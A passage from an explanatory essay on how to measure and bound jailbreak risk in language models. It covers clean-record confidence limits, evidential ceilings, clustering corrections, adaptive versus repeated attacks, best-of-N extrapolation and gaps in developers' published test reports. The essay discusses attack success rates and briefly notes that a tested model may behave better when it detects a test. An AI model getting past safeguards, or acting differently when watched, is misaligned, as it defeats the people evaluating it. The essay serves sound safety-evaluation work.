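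Even a competent attacker can do worse than random draws, because attackers spend much of their time on ideas that don't work. In the ten-attempt campaign, the first four attempts had an average rate of 2.5%. If half the prompts in $D$ are the staff-training request and the rest are outright requests, $R_D$ is about 10%, so the red-teamer was doing worse than random draws until she found a better framing. Over all ten attempts, her average was 30%. We could check whether an attacker does better than random draws by running random draws from $D$ alongside the attacker, but those draws would bound $R_D$ on their own.

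To limit the worst-case rate, we need an assumption about the prompts that nobody sent. The simplest is that attackers can choose only from a known list. If every prompt on the list fails 299 times in independent fresh conversations, $p_{\max}$ is below 1% with 95% confidence. We don't need to correct for the length of the list, because the certificate can be wrong only if the worst prompt fails 299 times in a row. But testing a list of 1,000 prompts takes 299,000 attempts, and people can type far more than 1,000 prompts.

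Some bandit algorithms guarantee that their average falls at most a known amount $r$ short of the best option's rate. If the attacker uses such an algorithm, $p_{\max}$ is at most $u+r$. These guarantees require either a short list of prompts or a regression that links the prompts, so the earlier difficulties return. Zhou and colleagues' separate null hypotheses for the model and the auditor reflect the same distinction between an attacker failing to find a weakness and the model not having one.

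### How far a clean record should shift a belief

Kaur measures a red-team result by how much it should change someone's mind. Take two hypotheses about a harm rate: an elevated rate $p_u$ and an acceptable rate $p_s$, which in most of Kaur's examples is half as high. If $n$ independent attempts produce no harm, the odds of elevated against acceptable risk change by the factor

$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^{n}.$$

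The "evidential ceiling" is the largest shift that a single result can produce on a fixed budget. Shifts towards safety and shifts away from it have separate ceilings. For a developer who wants a certificate, the relevant ceiling is the shift towards safety that a completely clean record produces.

Suppose an observer thinks the two hypotheses are equally likely before running AdvBench, a widely used benchmark of 520 harmful requests. If the hypotheses are rates of 1% and 0.5%, a clean run reduces the probability of elevated risk from 50% to 7%. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean run reduces it only to 44%. The table gives Kaur's sample sizes for stronger conclusions.

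| Aim, if no attempt produces harm | Elevated rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model at the elevated rate has under a 5% chance of a clean record | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Odds shift tenfold towards the acceptable rate | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Odds shift a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, which is enough for every entry in the first column but none in the other two. With 100,000 attempts, a clean record can't halve the odds if the elevated rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. How large a shift in the odds we need depends on how bad an unsafe release is compared with an unnecessary delay. A regulator who starts from even odds and considers the unsafe release 100 times as bad should ask for a hundredfold shift.

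A single harmful reply can be weaker evidence than a clean record. With 520 attempts, it is stronger only if the elevated rate is below about 0.13%. At an elevated rate of 1%, we would expect about five harmful replies, so seeing just one is evidence for the lower rate. If the question is instead whether the model can produce the harm at all, one reproducible jailbreak nearly settles it, while a clean record barely changes the odds.

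These calculations use prompts sent without adaptation. To cover other procedures, Kaur replaces the two harm rates with two elicitation rates: $q_1$, the chance that the procedure succeeds against an unsafe model, and $q_0$, the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. If a campaign has $q_1=90\%$ and $q_0=10\%$, one failure cuts the odds of elevated risk by a factor of nine, about as much as 4,400 clean prompts at an elevated rate of 0.1%. If $q_0$ is 85% instead, even five failures in a row cut the odds by less than a factor of nine. A high attack success rate therefore doesn't by itself make an attacker's failures informative.

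To measure $q_1$, the red-teamers need a positive control, a model they already know to be unsafe. If 18 of 20 campaigns break it, the 95% interval for $q_1$ is 68% to 99%. If the model under test were just as vulnerable, five independent campaigns would all fail with a probability of at most about 0.3%. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never publish the elicitation rate. The control's rate may also be too high for the tested model if that model notices the test and behaves better than usual.

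A model without refusal training is a poor control because it complies with outright requests, so even Ruth could break it every time. Her perfect record against that model wouldn't show that she is likely to find a narrow weakness like the one Tom found. A better control would be a model with a planted weakness of the kind the developer fears. Even then, the conclusion covers only weaknesses at least as easy to find as the planted one.

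### One trial or a hundred

Kaur counts a hundred probes from one expert as a single trial if the expert chooses each probe in light of the last. The martingale bounds count the same probes as a hundred attempts. Both counts are right, because the first applies to inferring what other attackers can do and the second to estimating the jailbreak rate on that expert's own probes.

If all hundred attempts fail, the clean-record limit on their average rate is 2.95%. The whole campaign counts as only one failed trial when estimating the chance that a new campaign of the same kind succeeds, so the upper limit on that chance is 95%. The two figures are consistent, because a hundred attempts at 2.95% each would produce at least one success 95% of the time. Only the first figure describes the campaign that took place. The next campaign may follow a different path, and we can learn how much the paths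 differ only by running more campaigns. Twenty failed campaigns would lower the limit on the next one's chance of success to 13.9%.

Now suppose that 10 of 20 campaigns produce a jailbreak. The Clopper–Pearson interval for the chance that a new campaign produces one is 27% to 73%, whether each campaign contained five prompts or five thousand. Longer campaigns may succeed more often, but they don't make the interval narrower. If the 20 campaigns made a total of 1,500 attempts and each stopped at its first success, the half-stake limit on the average jailbreak rate of those attempts would be 1.3%. This limit looks far more precise, but it doesn't bound the chance that a new campaign succeeds.

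The interval of 27% to 73% is valid only if the campaigns are independent and have the same chance of success. Kaur defines independent replication as starting again with a different operator or random seed and no shared state. If the red-teamers pass on what they learn, we can still treat each campaign as one attempt in the half-stake formula. The formula then gives a lower bound of 22% and an upper bound of 78% on the average chance of success over the 20 campaigns, each with 95% confidence. But the twenty-first campaign starts with everything the others discovered, so it may be more likely to succeed than any of them.

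If the aim is to predict what other attackers will do, the attackers themselves have to be a sample. Twenty campaigns by one expert tell us about that expert's next campaign. If four experts run five campaigns each, results from the same expert will resemble one another, and the 20 campaigns carry less information than 20 different experts would. The usual correction is the design effect,

$$1+(m-1)\rho,$$

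where $m$ is the number of results in each cluster and $\rho$ is the correlation between results in the same cluster. Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With $m=5$ and $\rho=0.5$, the design effect is 3, so the 20 campaigns are worth about seven.

Prompts written from templates cluster in the same way. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1 between prompts from the same template, the design effect is 3.4, so 1,000 prompts give about as much information as 294 independent ones. Kaur warns against putting 294 into the Clopper–Pearson formula, because the design effect only corrects a variance. If all 1,000 prompts fail, doing so gives a limit of 1.0%. A safe method treats each template's success rate as a single score. With 40 templates drawn at random and no successes, the clean-record argument limits $R_D$ to 7.2%, whatever the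 correlation. The 0.30% limit on the attempts made needs no correction, since it doesn't extend to other templates.

Kaur uses Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 to show how easily per-prompt and per-response rates get mixed up. The card reports that 4 of 328 held-out prompts led to a response that scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. The 95% interval for the per-prompt rate is 0.33% to 3.09%. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. If a prompt counted whenever any of its five responses was harmful, the share of harmful responses could be anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%. Users would care about this per-response rate because they receive responses, but we can't recover it from the published count.

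### Whether adaptive attackers beat simple ones

An attacker's failures would be more reassuring if we knew adaptation reliably made attacks stronger, but the evidence is mixed. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested an attack program that had up to ten tries at each request. After each try, it received feedback on whether it had got past a misuse monitor and whether the reply was harmful. They ran the program 20 times on each of 100 requests and compared it with repeating the first try.

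If the first try succeeds in $M$ of the 20 runs, $T$ independent repetitions should succeed with probability

$$1-\left(1-\frac{M}{20}\right)^{T}.$$

Averaged over the requests, repetition did better than adaptation for every number of tries from two to ten. With only 20 runs, this formula tends to underestimate repetition's success rate, so the small sample doesn't explain repetition's advantage. An automated search for better instructions to the attacker raised first-try success from 20% to 26%, but repetition still did better. When Kramár and colleagues gave the program successful and failed attempts from other runs, adaptation did better, but by a negligible margin.

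This experiment covered one attack program in one area, cyber misuse. *MT-JailBench*, the test suite for attacks over several turns, offers a broader comparison. Zhang and colleagues ran five published attacks on 159 harmful requests, first with each attack's original settings and up to 50 exchanges with the target, then with at most 10 exchanges and no restarts. They also compared each attack's own judge with a stricter rule that required three judges to agree. The table gives the success rates against GPT-5.

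| Attack | Large budget, own judge | Small budget, own judge | Large budget, three judges | Small budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |
| CoA | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| FITD | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| XTeaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |

The larger budget made little difference to Crescendo but more than doubled ActorBreaker's success rate under either judging rule. FITD seemed the second most effective attack under its own judge but was the least effective when all three judges had to agree. A developer who tested only with FITD could have concluded that GPT-5 was very weak or fairly strong, depending on the judging rule.

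Adapting within a conversation seems to help. Crescendo and XTeaming write each message in response to the conversation so far, while the other three attacks plan their messages in advance. With the small budget and three judges, Crescendo and XTeaming had the highest success rates on all four models tested. Replacing Crescendo's way of writing messages with another attack's also lowered its success rate. The attacks' messages differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adaptation. But it suggests that reacting to a conversation in progress may be more useful than revising a failed prompt between separate tries.

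*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, found that adaptive, iterative attacks accounted for most of the remaining successes on newer models, while static ways of disguising a request almost always failed. The study used 7,826 harmful requests and a majority vote of three judge models. Another version, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), adds Fable 5.1 as a third target and requires four of five judges to agree. Iterative attacks usually send more prompts per request than static ones, so some of their advantage may come from extra tries.

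The same problem arises in *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026), which tests AI agents that can use tools. The paper scores how much of a harmful task an agent completes, from 0 to 100. Its adaptive attack, STING, roughly doubled the average score for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 16.0 with a single prompt to 32.3, but raised Gemini 3 Flash's only from 45.9 to 50.9. STING's score for each task is the best result from up to ten strategies of up to ten turns each, while the single prompt was tried once, so part of the gain would have appeared without any adaptation.

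Talokar and colleagues also gave the same tasks to X-Teaming, the attack that did best against GPT-5 in *MT-JailBench*'s strictest comparison. Even with five strategies per task, this adaptive attacker scored lower than the single prompts on all five agents, and reached only 2.2 on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They expected this, because X-Teaming's designers built it for chat models. Still, an upper limit on X-Teaming's average score would have been far too low for the single prompts.

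### Larger budgets

Even an attacker who never adapts can do better by trying more often, and how much better depends on how the success rate varies between prompts. Suppose two models have the same average success rate of 1% per try. Every prompt works 1% of the time on the first model, while the rates on the second follow a Beta distribution with parameters 0.1 and 9.9, so about half the prompts work less than once in 10,000 tries and a few work often. The table gives the share of prompts that produce at least one jailbreak.

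| Independent tries per prompt | All prompts alike | Rates vary as Beta(0.1, 9.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 22% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 37% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 50% |

A test with one try per prompt can't tell these models apart. It can still provide an upper limit for larger budgets, because variation between prompts always lowers the share for a given average. If $R_D$ is at most $u$, the share of prompts that fall within $N$ independent tries is at most

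$$1-(1-u)^N .$$

A thousand random draws from $D$ without a success put $R_D$ below 0.30%, which limits the share to 26% for 100 tries per prompt and 95% for 1,000. These limits require no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but they quickly become too loose to use as the number of tries grows.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, aim for a sharper estimate by fitting a Beta distribution. Their method, SABER, makes $n$ tries at each prompt and finds the parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that best explain the numbers of successes. With a Beta distribution, the share of prompts still unbroken after $N$ tries is exactly

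$$\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)\,\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\beta)\,\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. For large $N$, this share shrinks in proportion to $N^{-\alpha}$. SABER therefore takes the observed share of unbroken prompts after $n$ tries and multiplies it by $(n/N)^{\alpha}$. In the Beta example above, 78% of prompts remain unbroken after 100 tries. Multiplying by $0.1^{0.1}$, or 0.79, gives 62% after 1,000 tries, close to the exact 63%.

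A simpler method uses each prompt's observed success rate, so it predicts that a prompt that has failed 100 times out of 100 will never work. Feng and colleagues compared this method with SABER on 159 requests, using three attacks, two target models and two judges. In predicting the results of 1,000 tries from 100, the simpler method was off by 12.0 percentage points on average and SABER by 1.7. SABER's largest error was 6 points, when it predicted 82.5% and the true figure was 88.6%.

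The ranking of attacks also changed with the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1 mini, an attack that makes small random changes to the text was less effective on the first try than a trained attack model called ADV-LLM, but overtook it by the fifteenth. After 1,000 tries, the random-change attack had a success rate of 92.6% under one of the judges, compared with 75.2% for ADV-LLM. A developer who tests attackers with only one try per request may therefore misidentify the strongest one.

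SABER's confidence intervals allow for error in estimating $\alpha$ but assume the Beta shape. That shape matters most for prompts that have never worked, and the data contain very little about them. Suppose 124 of 159 prompts fail 100 times each. The share of broken prompts will stay at 22% if those 124 can never work, but it will reach 71% after 10,000 tries per prompt if each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of working on any try. Even in the second case, there would be about a 29% chance of all 12,400 initial tries failing. The reported tests don't settle this, since the actual success rates after 1,000 tries were all between 72% and 100%, and a very robust model would leave many more prompts that had never worked.

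SABER also assumes that all tries at a prompt are independent and equally likely to succeed, which rules out learning. In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption by predicting how many tries it will take to get the first unsafe reply. They draw prompts at random and train a regression to predict this number from the prompt. On a second set of prompts, they adjust the predictions until at most a chosen share of prompts, say 10%, produce an unsafe reply sooner than predicted.

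Some prompts reach their limit on tries before the prediction can be checked. Davidov and colleagues compensate by weighting each prompt they can check by one over the probability that its limit would be high enough. If $\gamma$ is the largest possible weight and $m$ is the number of prompts in the second set, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the data, a new prompt withstands the predicted number of tries with probability at least

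$$1-\alpha-\sqrt{\frac{(2\gamma^2+5)\ln(1/\delta)}{m}},$$

where $\alpha$ is now the chosen share of early failures. With $\alpha=10\%$, $\delta=5\%$, 10,000 prompts and weights of up to 10, this guarantees only 65%. If every weight is 1, it guarantees 85%.

Each prompt's whole series of tries counts as one observation, as a campaign does for Kaur, so the tries may depend on one another in any way and an attacker can adapt freely while working on a prompt. But the prompts must be independent draws from one distribution, and they aren't if an attacker applies lessons from one prompt to the next. The limits on tries also can't depend on the replies, so a tester can't keep going because the replies look promising. Finally, the guarantee is for a randomly drawn prompt, not for one chosen by an attacker, who will look for prompts on which the model fails early.

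Reporting success at several budgets is often more useful than choosing one. Talokar and colleagues plot the share of tasks broken after one strategy, after two, and so on up to ten. The plot shows how the campaign rate $C_K$ grows for that attacker, where $K$ counts strategies. Predicting the share after an eleventh strategy would again require an assumption.

### What developers publish about their tests

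Kaur reviewed nine reports and system cards from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, published between 2023 and May 2025. Only one result in them included exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials, and none included the information needed to correct for clustering.

More recent documents describe a wider range of tests. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes internal and external jailbreak testing, checks against jailbreaks found in earlier periods, and new rounds of automated red-teaming. Elsewhere, OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tests. We need the number of independent requests to calculate a margin of error. With 200, the 95% interval for Astra's refusal rate would be about 87% to 95%, and with 2,000 it would be about 90% to 93%.

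Neither interval would cover attackers with new methods. Replaying old jailbreaks is a good way to check that a repair still works, but the developer has already had the chance to train against them. New automated attacks are more informative about unknown weaknesses, provided we know how many separate campaigns there were, how many attempts each could make and when each stopped.

The choice of test prompts can also raise the measured failure rate. For the GPT-5.2 system card of December 2025, OpenAI inserted known jailbreaks into harmful requests but left out the examples that all its models had consistently handled safely. The remaining, harder examples make differences between models easier to see, but they also produce a higher failure rate than the full set would.

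Even when a report gives the number of attempts allowed, its success rate is hard to interpret unless it also says whether the rate counts scenarios or attempts. According to Digital Applied (2026), an agency that summarised the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, adaptive prompt injections (instructions hidden in material the model reads) succeeded 0.41% of the time in coding tasks, with 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is the share of scenarios broken within 200 attempts, the model resisted a persistent attacker in almost every scenario. If it is the share of individual attempts that worked, and the attempts were independent, the share of scenarios broken could be from 0.41% to 56%.

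Kaur proposes a reporting template that would prevent this kind of confusion. It includes the trial unit, the exact counts, the number of replies per prompt, the correlation within clusters and both elicitation rates. An adaptive campaign also needs to report its stopping rule, which the template omits. The template specifies a Clopper–Pearson limit, which can fail when testers decide to stop because of the results.
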